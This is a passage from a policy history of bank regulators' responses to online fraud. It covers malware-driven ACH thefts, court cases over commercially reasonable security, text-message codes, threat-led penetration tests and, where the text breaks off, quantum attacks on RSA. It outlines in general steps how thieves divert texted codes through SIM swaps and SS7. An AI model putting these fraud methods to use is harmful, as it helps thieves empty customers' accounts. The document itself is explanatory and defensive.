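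The FBI issued its alert on November 3. The victims included town governments and school districts as well as firms, according to *Fraudulent Automated Clearing House (ACH) Transfers Connected to Malware and Work-at-Home Scams* (2009), from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI runs with two partners. Some thieves used a stolen login to create a new user on the victim's account. The FBI put attempted losses at $100 million as of October, Prince (2009) reported in *eWeek*. Many of the accounts were at community banks and credit unions, and in several cases the bank itself lacked proper firewalls or antivirus software.

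The total amount stolen is uncertain. The FBI confirmed to Krebs in October that thieves had stolen $40 million by August 2009, a figure that included cases going back to 2004. The Reeves Report's blog post *Online banking fraud at 120 million* (2010) quotes an estimate that small businesses lost $25 million in the third quarter of 2009 alone, or nearly $2 million a week. Krebs wrote that gangs had stolen at least $100 million in 2009, but the FBI's figure of about $100 million was for attempted thefts, and banks stop or recover some transfers.

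The starting date is uncertain too. None of Krebs's sources remembered a case of this kind before the second half of 2008. But a former investigations manager at an online financial company wrote to him that the firm had fought the same East European groups since 2003. It had repaid customers in full and had them sign non-disclosure agreements to protect its reputation. If other firms did the same, the FBI's 2004 date may be right.

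NACHA gave the most practical advice, in its bulletin of December 2, 2009. It advised banks to use multifactor authentication for businesses that send transfers, require two people at the business to approve each payment, confirm payments through a separate channel, send alerts about unusual activity, and set limits to suit each customer. It advised businesses to check their accounts daily and preferably to bank from a computer used for nothing else.

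Login tokens did not always prevent theft. The business Ferma lost money even though it logged in with a six-digit code that changed every 30 or 60 seconds, because malware sent payments while the account holder was online. Schneier, in *Hacking Two-Factor Authentication* (September 2009), argued from this case that banks should authenticate the transaction instead of the person.

Readers replied that some European banks already did. At several Swedish banks, a customer typed the payee's account number and the amount into a device that was not connected to the computer. The device calculated a code from those numbers, so if malware changed the payee or the amount, the code no longer matched the payment. The method depends on customers paying attention, and one reader with eight years' experience serving the public doubted that most people would read the payment details before confirming.

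The FDIC also held a symposium on the thefts and invited the White House's cybersecurity coordinator to speak. But the supervisors did not set a new standard until mid-2011, 22 months after the FDIC's first alert.

### The supplement of June 2011

The FFIEC agencies issued the supplement on June 28, 2011. They blamed fraudsters for "losses of hundreds of millions of dollars" from account takeovers and unauthorised transfers, citing IC3's annual reports for 2005 to 2009. They were concerned that controls banks had installed under the 2005 guidance had "become less effective". Since virtually any authentication method can fail, they wrote, banks should not rely on a single control to authorise a high-risk transaction.

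The supplement set a minimum frequency for risk assessments. The 2005 guidance had asked banks to reassess risks "periodically". Banks now had to do so at least every twelve months, as well as whenever new information appeared and before they launched a new electronic service. They had to consider changes in threats, in their customers and in what customers could do online, as well as actual thefts at the bank or elsewhere in the industry. They also had to keep reviewing the controls they had set up in 2006.

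The agencies kept their definition of a high-risk transaction but now asked banks to use stronger controls as a transaction's risk increased. They considered business accounts riskier than consumer accounts because business payments were larger and more frequent. They recommended that banks offer multifactor authentication to business customers but did not require it.

Layered security had been one option in 2005, but the agencies now expected it for all high-risk systems. They made two elements compulsory and listed nine kinds of control that a bank might include, such as approval by two people on different devices and limits on the size, timing and recipients of payments.

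Banks had to detect and respond to suspicious activity both when a customer logged in and when anyone started a transfer to another party. The agencies had reviewed thefts and concluded that monitoring could have prevented many of them, because the transfers looked nothing like the customer's normal payments. Monitoring comes close to what Schneier had asked for, since it examines the payment as well as the login. It can also work when the thief has every password and code.

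**Controlling administrative functions.** On a business account, an administrator decides which employees can make payments and how large the payments can be. If a firm requires two employees to approve each transfer, one employee's login is not enough to steal money, but a thief with the administrator's login can create a second user and approve the theft. Banks therefore had to protect administrators' logins more strongly than ordinary users', for example by asking for another check before a change took effect or by notifying the customer straight after it.

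The agencies also downgraded two controls that banks had widely adopted after 2005. Neither could serve any longer as a bank's primary control:

- **Simple device identification** recognises a computer by an ordinary cookie, or by its location or internet address. Thieves could copy the cookie and hide their location. The agencies preferred cookies that work only once, combined with a "fingerprint" of many features of the computer.
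- **Basic challenge questions** ask for facts such as a mother's maiden name or a high school. Anyone might find these with a search engine or on a social network. The agencies preferred several harder questions, including a nonsensical one that only the real customer would recognise as false.

A keylogger can also capture the answers to hard security questions. The agencies' partial solution was for the bank to hold back some of its questions in each session, so that a thief who recorded one login would not have every answer.

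Out-of-band confirmation remained optional. The agencies warned that it might not work if the customer confirmed the payment on the same device used to order it, since malware could control that device. They also acknowledged that an attack in the middle of a session could defeat one-time codes. Schneier had described this attack more than six years earlier.

Banks also had to tell business customers which protections did not apply to them. Regulation E does not limit losses on business accounts, and a firm that knew this would have more reason to check its balance every day.

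Banks had about six months to comply with the 2011 supplement, less than half the time they had in 2005. The FFIEC (2011) announced that examiners would start formal assessments in January 2012. The FDIC expected compliance by January 1, according to its record of the *FFIEC Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (2011). The credit union supervisor went further and headed its letter "Compliance Required by January 2012" (NCUA, *Online Member Authentication Guidance* (2011)). In December 2011 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an advisory on how banks should report account takeovers.

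Few of the supplement's controls were new. NACHA had recommended approval by two people, separate confirmation, alerts and payment limits almost 19 months earlier, so a lack of known remedies cannot explain the long delay. NACHA's advice was optional, but bank examiners would now check for monitoring and for controls on administrators.

### Two businesses sue their banks

Some victims went to court under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which leaves a loss with the customer if the bank's security was commercially reasonable and the bank acted in good faith. One case was decided on the security requirement and another on good faith.

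In January 2009 an employee of Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, fell for a phishing e-mail and entered the company's login details and a token code on a fake page. Thieves used them to send out about $1.9 million the same day, and the company's bank, Comerica, failed to recover about $560,000 of it. In the resulting lawsuit, the judge accepted the token system as commercially reasonable. But in June 2011 he decided that Comerica had not acted in good faith, because it had approved the transfers despite several warning signs, as Eric Goldman's blog explained in *Bank Might Bear Loss for Fraudulent Money Transfers Initiated From Its Website*. Comerica therefore had to bear the loss.

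The second case concerned the quality of the security itself. Patco, a small building contractor in Maine, used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly for its weekly payroll. It always made these payments on Fridays, from its own offices, and never for more than $36,634.74 at once. Over seven days starting May 7, 2009, thieves made six transfers totaling $588,851.26 to people Patco had never paid. They knew an employee's password and the answers to her challenge questions. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, and Patco lost the remaining $345,444.43, according to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012).

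Ocean Bank had chosen its system to comply with the 2005 guidance. The software gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, based on factors such as the computer, its location and the size of the payment. A score above 750 triggered the challenge questions. Patco's scores had usually run from 10 to 214, but the first fraudulent transfer scored 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores, and after the thieves answered the questions, the money went out the next day.

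In June 2008 the bank had also lowered the payment size that triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff had to answer them for every transfer. This gave a keylogger many more chances to record the answers. It also made the risk score nearly useless, because suspicious payments now triggered the same questions as normal ones. The company that supplied the questions had warned in 2005 against relying on them in this way.

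Patco learned of the thefts only on the evening of May 13, when one of its owners received a letter about payments that had bounced because the account numbers were invalid. An outside technician later found traces of Zeus, a well-known banking malware, on Patco's computers. But the clean-up software had deleted the file needed to show what Zeus had stolen, so nobody could prove that it had captured the answers.

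The district court sided with the bank in August 2011, but the appeals court reversed that ruling on July 3, 2012. The bank had increased the risk of fraud by asking for the answers every time. It could have reviewed high-risk payments or alerted the customer, but did neither. The judges found that these failures together, rather than any single one, made the security commercially unreasonable. They sent the case back to the lower court without awarding Patco the money, and left open what duties Patco itself might have had.

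This was the first federal appeals court opinion to reject a bank's claim that its security was commercially reasonable, according to Proskauer's *Door to Increased Liability for Banks Opened by U.S. Court of Appeals*. The bank lost even though its chosen technology fully complied with the 2005 guidance, according to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012). The judges quoted the guidance at length, including its advice to adjust security as threats change, and looked at how the bank had run the system.

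The lawyer Scott Fryzel asked whether courts would also hold banks liable for falling short of the stricter 2011 supplement. Patco's case was a poor test of that because the thefts occurred two years before the agencies published the supplement.

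## 2007–2024: Mobile banking and text-message codes

While criminals were emptying business accounts through infected PCs, US banks were moving customers to mobile banking. Bank of America opened the service to online customers in selected markets in March 2007 and nationwide in May. Customers could check balances, pay bills and transfer money, and by 2008 more than a million had signed up, according to Finextra's *Bank of America signs one million to m-banking* (2008).

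Banks also texted customers one-time codes to confirm logins and payments, often ones made on a computer. A thief could therefore profit from controlling someone's phone number even if the owner never used the phone for banking.

### Early advice and early fraud

US supervisors wrote about banking by phone before most customers could try it. The FDIC's *Wireless Networks and Customer Access* (2002), a letter issued five years before Bank of America launched mobile banking, suggested that banks encrypt information all the way between the customer and the bank. Under older versions of the protocol that phones used to reach the internet, the phone company decrypted the data and re-encrypted it before passing it on, so the customer's details were briefly readable on a computer the bank did not control. The letter also suggested that banks check customers' identity separately from the phone company's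 own checks. Banks that later sent codes by text did roughly the opposite, relying on the phone company to deliver the code to the right person.

The FFIEC agencies followed in August 2003 with guidance for examiners on "wireless banking", in *Appendix E* of the FFIEC's *E-Banking Booklet* (2003). They called encryption "essential" because attackers can record wireless communications and replay them. They also worried that customers might choose short, easily guessed passwords because typing one letter on a phone keypad could take several key presses. The agencies compared losing a phone with a stored access code to losing a bank card with the PIN written on it.

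Supervisors addressed mobile banking early, but they had little fraud to learn from. A paper that FinDev Gateway (2008) posted in March 2008 described providers' experience of the risks as still limited. It concluded that banks could use operational controls to make up for less secure phone technology, and so could serve anyone with a mobile phone.

The first serious thefts involving phones targeted text-message codes rather than mobile banking itself. In September 2010 the Spanish security company S21sec reported that criminals had extended Zeus, the malware later found on Patco's computers, to phones. On an infected computer, Zeus prompted the customer for a phone number, and the thieves texted that number a link to a supposed security program. Once installed, the program forwarded the bank's texts to the thieves, who already had the customer's password.

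In December 2012, two years after the first discovery, the security companies Check Point and Versafe reported that criminals had used this method to steal more than €36 million from over 30,000 bank customers in Italy, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. They called the operation Eurograbber. Both companies sold products against such attacks, but their report described thefts that had already happened.

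In *Mobile Banking* (2011), an article in the FDIC's journal for examiners and bankers, the FDIC analyst Jeffrey Kopchik wrote that problems with malware on mobile devices "have been limited". This was a fair description of the United States, where few consumers received codes by text, but he expected phones to become a prime target.

The table compares the spread of mobile banking with what was known about fraud. The usage figures come from Federal Reserve surveys, as reported in *Consumers and Mobile Financial Services* (Federal Reserve, 2012), Federal Reserve (2013) and *The Steps to Managing MFS Risk* (Razook, 2016). The last figure covers only phone users with a bank account, so it is not strictly comparable with the first two.

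| Year | US phone users who had banked by phone in the past 12 months | Fraud and weaknesses made public |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | No survey | Malware forwards texted codes to thieves in Spain |
| 2011 | 21% | FDIC analyst describes malware problems as limited |
| 2012 | 28% | Eurograbber thefts of more than €36 million in Europe |
| 2013 | 33% | 1,038 US identity theft complaints involving phone accounts in January |
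| 2014 | 39% | Researchers intercept text messages through the phone network |
| 2015 | 43% | No comparable figure |

The complaints went to the Federal Trade Commission. Its chief technologist, Lorrie Cranor, published the count in June 2016 after a thief had hijacked her phone account. The monthly number had risen to 2,658 by January 2016. It includes both accounts that thieves opened in a victim's name and existing accounts they took over, and it does not show how many led to bank thefts.

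None of this gives a total for money stolen through mobile banking in the United States. The law firm Carlton Fields wrote in 2016 that there had already been many incidents of mobile banking fraud, but it gave no figures.

### Whether the 2011 supplement covered phones

The FFIEC's 2011 supplement on malware was about internet banking, but according to Kopchik it applied to mobile banking too. He wrote that having the phone should not be enough to get into the account, and that customers should face the strong authentication described in the FFIEC's guidance. Kopchik was a well-placed official, but his article did not bind examiners, and he noted that it "should not be considered supervisory guidance".

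Kopchik's advice depended on whether customers used text commands, the phone's web browser or the bank's app. He ranked texts as the least secure because banks cannot encrypt them and thieves can send them in a bank's name. He suggested that banks move customers to the other two methods and keep texts for less sensitive purposes, perhaps to confirm transactions that customers had started elsewhere.

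A texted code is a confirmation of that kind, so the advice did not rule it out. However, Kopchik also described a way to attack it. A phone must prove its identity to a cell tower, but the tower does not have to prove its identity to the phone, so a criminal could build a false tower, make nearby phones connect to it using an older, weaker standard, and take over the connection.

Apps had their own flaws. In a test by the security company viaForensics, 44% of financial apps passed, 31% earned a warning and 25% failed because they stored sensitive data such as passwords on the phone in readable form. Financial apps still did better than any other category, and no social networking apps passed.

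A year later, FDIC staff returned to the subject in *Mobile Payments* (2012), which argued that existing laws on risk control and consumer protection applied to phone payments as they did to any others. Digital Transactions reported that this article, too, gave only the staff's views.

### Appendix E of April 2016

The agencies set out joint expectations for banking on phones on April 29, 2016. The document is also called Appendix E, but it belongs to a different booklet in the examiners' handbook, the one on retail payments. Lynch (2016), in *How device intelligence can help FIs improve mobile banking security*, welcomed the 18-page document as far more detailed than the 2011 supplement, which critics had found vague. Michael Lynch worked for InAuth, which sold tools for recognising phones, so he had a commercial interest in identifying several places where banks would need them.

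The agencies wrote Appendix E for examiners, though they expected bankers to read it. They recommended controls in seven areas, which NextGen Financial Services Report's *FFIEC Releases Guidance on Risk Management for Mobile Financial Services* (2016) lists: enrolment, authentication, development and distribution of apps, app security, contracts, customer awareness, and monitoring. For each way of reaching the bank, they described particular weaknesses. Banking Exchange's *Watch out for mobile money risks* gives the fullest account of them:

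- **Text messages** typically travel without encryption, and a thief can fake the sender. Lynch's advice to banks was to leave account details out of texts, tell customers which kinds of text to expect, and check phones for malware that forwards messages.
- **Mobile websites** expose customers to the weaknesses of phone browsers, a common starting point for attacks. Browsers may lack protection against phishing, and a malicious page can redirect the customer or infect the phone.
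- **Apps** may come from unofficial stores, where nobody has checked them, or may store passwords in readable form. The agencies wanted apps to keep no sensitive information on the phone and to wipe it from memory when the customer leaves. Customers should log in to the app separately from unlocking the phone, and do so again after a period without use.
- **Wireless payments** at a shop's till can leak data to someone who intercepts the signal. Criminals can also load stolen identity details into a payment app, so banks should verify who is enrolling.

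The agencies were close to prescriptive on one point, saying that banks "should not use" mobile payment apps that rely on a single authentication factor, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Guidance for financial institutions recommends biometrics on mobile*. They suggested fingerprints, face or voice recognition, or a check through a separate channel, depending on the risk.

The agencies set no deadline for complying with Appendix E, and neither the OCC's bulletin to national banks (OCC, 2016) nor the FDIC's letter, *Mobile Financial Services* (2016), gives one. The OCC applied the appendix to every bank offering mobile services and asked small banks to adopt practices in proportion to their risks. Examiners received a set of procedures with seven objectives, which David Lott of the Atlanta Fed advised banks to use as a self-assessment checklist (Lott, 2016, *FFIEC Weighs In on Mobile Channel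 Risks*). Banks could therefore face questions from examiners as soon as the appendix was published.

Appendix E came nine years after Bank of America's national launch. The industry had been "anxiously awaiting" mobile rules, according to Aite-Novarica's *The FFIEC Gets It Right With New Mobile Banking Guidance*. The delay looks less serious given that the 2011 supplement already required layered security for high-risk transactions. Nobody had published a credible figure for US losses from mobile banking, so it is hard to say that the agencies were late in responding to a particular crime in the US. They were late in responding to the theft of texted codes, which had already happened in Europe, and Appendix E offered the least guidance on that threat. Todd Thiemann of Nok Nok Labs, a company selling alternatives to passwords, told Biometric Update that the FFIEC was looking for ways to compensate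 for the risk "without saying explicitly don't use SMS OTPs", meaning one-time codes sent by text.

### How a thief receives someone else's code

Banks text codes to customers to check that they have their phones. A correct code shows only that someone can read messages sent to the customer's number. That person is usually the customer, but a thief can receive the codes by changing the phone company's record of which phone is linked to the number.

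One way to intercept the codes is a "SIM swap", in which a thief takes over the customer's phone number. The SIM is the card that identifies a phone to its network. The thief contacts the phone company, pretends to be the customer, reports a lost phone and asks for the number on a new SIM. In a variant, the thief moves the number to a different company. The customer's phone loses service, and the bank's codes go to the thief's phone. The thief needs no technical skill, only some personal details and a helpful or corrupt employee.

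The other method uses Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), the set of protocols that phone companies use to tell one another where to send calls and texts. Engineers designed it for a small group of companies that trusted each other. When a German customer lands in Spain and switches on a phone, the Spanish network tells the German one that the customer is now there, and the German network sends calls and texts to Spain. An attack copies this routine:

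1. The thief obtains the customer's bank password and phone number, for example by phishing.
2. The thief gains access to SS7, by paying a phone company somewhere in the world or by breaking into one.
3. Through it, the thief tells the customer's phone company that the phone has just joined a network under the thief's control.
4. The phone company updates its records without asking the phone.
5. The thief logs in to the bank and orders a transfer. The bank texts a code, and the phone company delivers it to the thief.

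The customer has made no mistake in steps 2 to 5 and never sees the code. Encrypting the connection between the customer's phone and the nearest tower does not help, because the message never goes to that tower.

Banks cannot repair SS7, and bank supervisors have no power over phone companies. They can only tell banks how much to rely on texts.

### Demonstrations and the NIST proposal

In December 2008, the German researcher Tobias Engel showed at a hackers' conference that SS7 could reveal a phone's location, which was a privacy problem but no use for stealing codes. At the same annual conference in December 2014, Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl, separately presented ways to intercept calls and texts. These were the first demonstrations that bore directly on bank codes, and they were very public, as *The Washington Post* had reported the findings a few days earlier.

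Telephone companies had already warned banks about texts for other reasons. In November 2012 iTnews reported that Communications Alliance, the Australian telecoms industry's association, considered texts unsafe for approving bank transfers. Fraudsters in Australia had been moving victims' numbers between phone companies. The association also had an interest in avoiding blame for the losses.

On April 17, 2016, twelve days before the FFIEC agencies published Appendix E, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed Nohl listening to a US congressman's calls with the congressman's consent. Nohl had started with only the phone number.

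The strongest official reaction came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US federal agencies. In July 2016, NIST called texted codes "deprecated" in its draft digital identity guidelines and announced that future versions would no longer allow them. CU Times' *Criminals Exploit Text Message Authentication* (2016) reported that NIST did this because attackers could intercept or redirect the messages, and that it explained in a blog post that it was not yet banning them.

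NIST dropped the announced ban in the final text of June 2017 and instead classed texted codes as "restricted". An agency could keep using them if it assessed the risk, told users about it, offered at least one alternative that was not restricted and had a plan for moving away from them. NIST also recommended, but did not require, that agencies check for signs of a hijacked number, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

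A focus group of the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, overstated NIST's position when it reported that NIST had advised against any use of text messages to authenticate financial transactions. NIST's guidelines bind federal agencies rather than banks, and even the 2016 draft only announced a future ban.

A good argument for the softer version is that a texted code still stops a thief who has only a password, which describes most thieves, and works on any phone without an app. The ITU group expected smartphones to take years to replace basic phones in many countries, so it suggested moving large and busy accounts, such as those of businesses, to encrypted smartphone apps first. That rule would have been workable for bank supervisors too, since they already ranked transactions by risk.

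### The German thefts and what Europe allowed

Criminals began using the SS7 method against bank customers about two years after the 2014 demonstrations. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in May 2017 that thieves had used it to empty German bank accounts, though nobody published the total loss. The phone company O2-Telefónica confirmed that an attack through a foreign phone company's network had redirected texts for some of its German customers in mid-January. The thieves first collected passwords and phone numbers through fake e-mails, then logged in, mostly at night, when customers were less likely to notice.

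In Britain, Metro Bank confirmed in early 2019 that a small number of its customers had been targets of a similar attack.

These thefts came as the European Union was finishing binding rules on payments. From September 14, 2019, its technical standards required banks to use two factors, with some exemptions, when a customer accessed an account online or made an electronic payment. For remote payments, the code also had to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that it would not work for a different payment. The Swedish devices that Schneier's readers had described in 2009 used the same principle.

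Texted codes remained acceptable under the European rule. In a June 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority treated a code received on a device as evidence that the customer held the device. It later explained that the item the customer possesses is the SIM card linked to the phone number. A thief who has hijacked the number also has a SIM card linked to it, and a thief who intercepts texts through SS7 needs no card. The rule therefore addressed malware that alters payments but not the theft of texted codes.

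An EU bank could of course do more than the rule demanded, and many German banks dropped texts in favour of apps.

### Singapore and the OCBC scam

Singapore had expected its banks to use two-factor logins since 2005, but criminals also stole through the phone network there. In September 2021 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the police and the telecoms regulator disclosed that criminals had broken into foreign phone companies' systems and used them to divert texted codes. Between September and December 2020, the criminals made about S$500,000 in fraudulent card payments from 75 customers' accounts.

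Three months after the disclosure, criminals caused much larger losses with a simpler trick. They sent texts in the name of OCBC, one of Singapore's three big banks, that claimed there was a problem with the customer's account and linked to a fake login page. Anyone sending a bulk text could enter a bank's name as the sender, and phones group messages by sender, so the fake texts appeared in the same thread as OCBC's real ones.

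The customer typed in the login details and then the genuine code that OCBC sent. With these, the thieves could set up OCBC's "digital token", the part of the bank's app that approves transactions, on their own phone. After that, they needed no more codes from the customer. Many victims lost their savings within minutes while trying to reach the bank by phone, some of them during the Christmas holidays.

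The police first reported at least 469 victims and losses of S$8.5 million. The final count was 790 customers and S$13.7 million. OCBC repaid all of them as a gesture of goodwill.

On January 19, 2022, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced measures that banks had to put in place within two weeks. The main ones were:

- Banks would remove clickable links from texts and e-mails to retail customers.
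- A new digital token would not work until at least 12 hours after activation.
- A request to change a customer's phone number or e-mail address would trigger a notice to the old one.
- Customers would by default receive an alert for every transfer above S$100 or a lower amount.

The 12-hour wait is the most interesting of these measures because it works even after the customer has given away all their login details. It stretches a theft from minutes to half a day, during which the real customer may see a notice and call the bank. The drawback is that honest customers also have to wait when they buy a new phone. The ban on links resembles the one that Hong Kong's supervisor imposed on e-mails in 2004, but it came 17 years later, after texts had replaced e-mail as the usual way for banks to reach customers.

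In May 2022 MAS also required OCBC to hold about S$330 million in additional capital because of failings in the bank's response to the scam. In June MAS announced a second set of measures, including an emergency "kill switch" that lets customers freeze their own accounts. From the end of January 2023 the telecoms regulator required organisations to register the sender names they use for texts, and phone companies labelled texts from unregistered names as likely scams.

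On July 9, 2024, MAS and the association announced that the major retail banks would phase out text-message codes for logins over the next three months for customers who had activated a digital token. Other customers could still receive codes. Logging in with a token does not involve the kind of code that the OCBC thieves collected, so a customer has no code to type into a fake page and a thief gains nothing by diverting texts. A thief can still persuade a customer to approve a login on the real app.

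In December 2024 Singapore also set rules on who pays for certain phishing losses. The bank pays if it fails in a duty such as imposing the 12-hour wait or sending real-time alerts. If the bank meets its duties but the phone company does not, the phone company pays. If both meet their duties, the customer pays.

MAS took its first measures about a month after the large losses began, faster than any US response to phishing or malware. It acted against links and slow alerts within weeks. But Singapore had been warned well before the losses, and it began removing text-message codes only nine and a half years after the 2014 demonstrations.

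### The US guidance of August 2021

On August 11, 2021, the FFIEC agencies replaced their 2005 guidance and its 2011 supplement with *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. The new guidance widened the scope from customers to everyone and everything that logs in to a bank's systems, including employees, board members, outside companies and accounts used only by software.

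The US agencies also changed their view of layered security. In 2005 a bank could keep password logins if it added other suitable controls. In 2021 the agencies wrote that a single factor, even with layered security, had proved inadequate for customers making high-risk transactions and for users such as system administrators, and that multifactor authentication or "controls of equivalent strength" could reduce the risk more effectively. This is the closest the US agencies have come to requiring a second factor from customers, although many bankers thought the 2005 guidance already required one.

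The agencies warned that some second factors have weaknesses, such as codes that a hacker can capture on their way to the customer. They did not tell banks to stop sending codes, limit their use to small payments or offer an alternative, as NIST had told federal agencies to do. Their list of example controls for resetting a password includes sending a code to a device the customer registered earlier. It also includes procedures for when a customer's phone number or phone company changes. These procedures are the right check against a hijacked number, but banks may choose whether to adopt them.

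The new text is also less strict than the old one in other ways. The supplement had required a risk assessment at least every twelve months, but banks now need only make "periodic" ones. Monitoring for unusual transfers and stronger protection for administrators on business accounts were compulsory in 2011 but became examples in an appendix. The agencies described practices that had "been shown to be effective," said they were imposing no new regulatory requirements, and set no compliance date. The Federal Reserve's rule confirming that guidance is not binding had taken effect three months earlier, which probably explains much of the wording.

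One passage dealt with a newer kind of login, by companies that collect a customer's data from several banks for budgeting or lending. Some of these companies log in with the customer's own password and keep it, while others use a separate connection with credentials that the bank issues. The agencies asked banks to assess the risks of both methods and suggested comparing the controls with those that apply when customers log in themselves.

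In the terms used to measure delays, the record on texted codes is as follows.

| Date | Texted codes |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | December 2014, for interception through SS7 |
| First criminal use | 2010 with malware on phones; January 2017 through SS7 |
| First large losses | 2012 in Europe; 2021 in the United States |
| First alert | April 2016, when the FFIEC agencies warned that texts lack encryption |
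| First specific expectation | None from US supervisors; January 2022 in Singapore |
| Compliance date | None in the United States; February 2022 in Singapore |

The US loss date is a judgement, because the FBI's figures on hijacked phone numbers do not separate out bank accounts. The FBI received 320 complaints from 2018 to 2020, with losses of about $12 million, and 1,611 complaints in 2021 alone, with losses of more than $68 million. Many of these thefts were of cryptocurrency, which bank supervisors do not oversee. When a thief used a hijacked number to take money from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E generally made the bank bear the loss. This gave banks some reason of their own to improve the codes, which may be why the agencies felt less need to insist.

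If the 2021 guidance counts as the first specific expectation, the delay between demonstration and guidance was six years and eight months. That is a generous reading, because the guidance's warning about intercepted codes gave examiners nothing to check. By that test, US regulators had still not set a specific expectation at the end of 2024. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into several US phone companies, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to stop using texted codes. In August 2025, BID Daily Newsletter's *Rethinking SMS for Two-Factor Authentication* (2025) was still urging community banks to consider alternatives.

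## 2014–2026: Attack tests ordered by supervisors, and preparation for quantum computers

Supervisors mostly tightened login rules after thefts, even where researchers had shown the weakness years before. They moved earlier on attack tests and preparation for quantum computers. Since 2014 they have ordered tests in which hired attackers try to break into large banks, first in the United Kingdom and later in Hong Kong and the European Union. They have also pressed banks to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break, although nobody is known to have built one large enough to do it.

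### How an ordered attack works

In an ordinary penetration test, a bank hires testers to look for weaknesses in a system it has chosen, and the staff who defend that system often know about the test. A threat-led penetration test copies the methods of real attackers. The testers attack live systems without warning the defenders, and a supervisor oversees the exercise.

The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in June 2014. It had made cyber attacks a priority the year before and had urged the Treasury and the two financial regulators to plan tests of the sector, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. Besides banks, CBEST covers payment systems, clearing houses and other market infrastructure. A test usually runs as follows:

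1. The supervisor asks a bank to take part and agrees with it which services matter most, such as payments. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test.
2. A threat intelligence company studies who would want to attack this bank and how they work. It also collects what an attacker could learn from outside, such as leaked passwords or the job titles of staff.
3. From this research, the companies write scenarios, each with a type of attacker and a goal.
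4. A second company carries out the attack on the live systems. The control group can stop it at any time.
5. The testers show the defenders what they did, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.
6. The supervisor reviews the plan and follows up on it.

In a typical scenario, the testers imitate criminals who want to send false payments. They phish an employee's login and use it to look for an administrator's password. If they reach the payment system, they record proof of their access and stop before any money moves.

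Each test is therefore a demonstration, but the supervisor orders it for a particular bank. When an attack has just worked on the bank's own systems, the board cannot dismiss it as easily as the FDIC dismissed relay attacks in 2005.

### Hong Kong and the European Union

The HKMA announced its version in May 2016 as part of its Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative. Three months earlier, thieves had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and stolen $81 million with false payment messages. As with phishing in 2004, Hong Kong acted after a loss abroad but before a comparable one at home. Under the programme, banks first rate their own exposure to cyber attacks. Those with a medium or high rating must then undergo a simulated attack, which the HKMA calls iCAST.

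The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common European Union method for attack tests, in May 2018. National authorities did not have to adopt it, but more than a dozen did. A bank with branches in several countries could then do one test that the supervisors in all of those countries would accept, instead of a separate test for each.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 17, 2025, made the tests a legal duty. Financial firms selected by their authorities, mainly the largest and most connected, must carry out a threat-led test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval. The test must cover critical functions on live systems, and detailed rules from 2025 require the attack itself to last at least 12 weeks. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must hire outside testers.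 Other firms may use their own staff but must hire outside testers for every third test. US bank supervisors had no equivalent requirement when DORA took effect.

Firms cannot fail these tests under either the British or the EU scheme. Testers nearly always find something, and a bank that feared a bad mark would have a reason to choose easy scenarios. But supervisors can insist that firms fix the weaknesses. Under DORA, the firm must give its authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, and it receives a certificate that other EU authorities recognise. In Britain, regulators can use their ordinary powers over a bank that does not fix what the testers found. US examiners might also use test results under the rule of November 2026, since a successful attack on a bank's payment system is good evidence that material harm is foreseeable rather than speculative.

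### What the tests found

By mid-2017 nearly all of the 30-odd firms that UK regulators considered central to the financial system had completed a first CBEST test. At the time, only the firms that took part saw the results, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The regulators now publish a summary each year. In the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), they asked other firms to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems and use the findings in internal audits.

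Most of these weaknesses are ordinary. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* pointed to delays in installing software fixes and weak control over who can log in to what. The regulators wrote that the tests "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. Testers have also found passwords stored where an intruder could read them, staff who fell for deceptive messages, and monitoring that missed the attack.

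Such basic faults persist more than a decade after CBEST began, possibly because banks do not fix them properly. Another possible reason is that a large bank has thousands of systems, so it can fix every fault in one report and still have similar faults elsewhere. Supervisors can tell from the full reports whether the same bank made the same mistake twice, but readers of the published summaries cannot, because the summaries do not name firms.

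This secrecy is justified because attackers could use a detailed report to break into a bank, but it makes the benefit of the tests hard to measure from outside. The summaries also add nothing that an examiner could enforce. The regulators introduced no new expectations in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), which A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) dates to January 2026.

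Each test also takes months, occupies two specialist companies, and carries some risk of disrupting real customers, so supervisors concentrate on large firms. Even these may wait three years between tests, which is a long time when AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that smaller firms have fewer staff and less money for security, and that many depend on outside software suppliers.

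Tests of single firms can also miss failures that hit many banks at once, for example through a shared supplier. The committee wanted future exercises to focus more on such failures, and the Bank of England is adding AI scenarios to those exercises.

### How a quantum computer would break bank encryption

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's computer must agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be monitoring. They do this with public-key encryption, which uses calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the main methods, the bank publishes a number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. The product typically has 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes from it in a useful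 amount of time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could. His method turns the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern. To split 15, for example:

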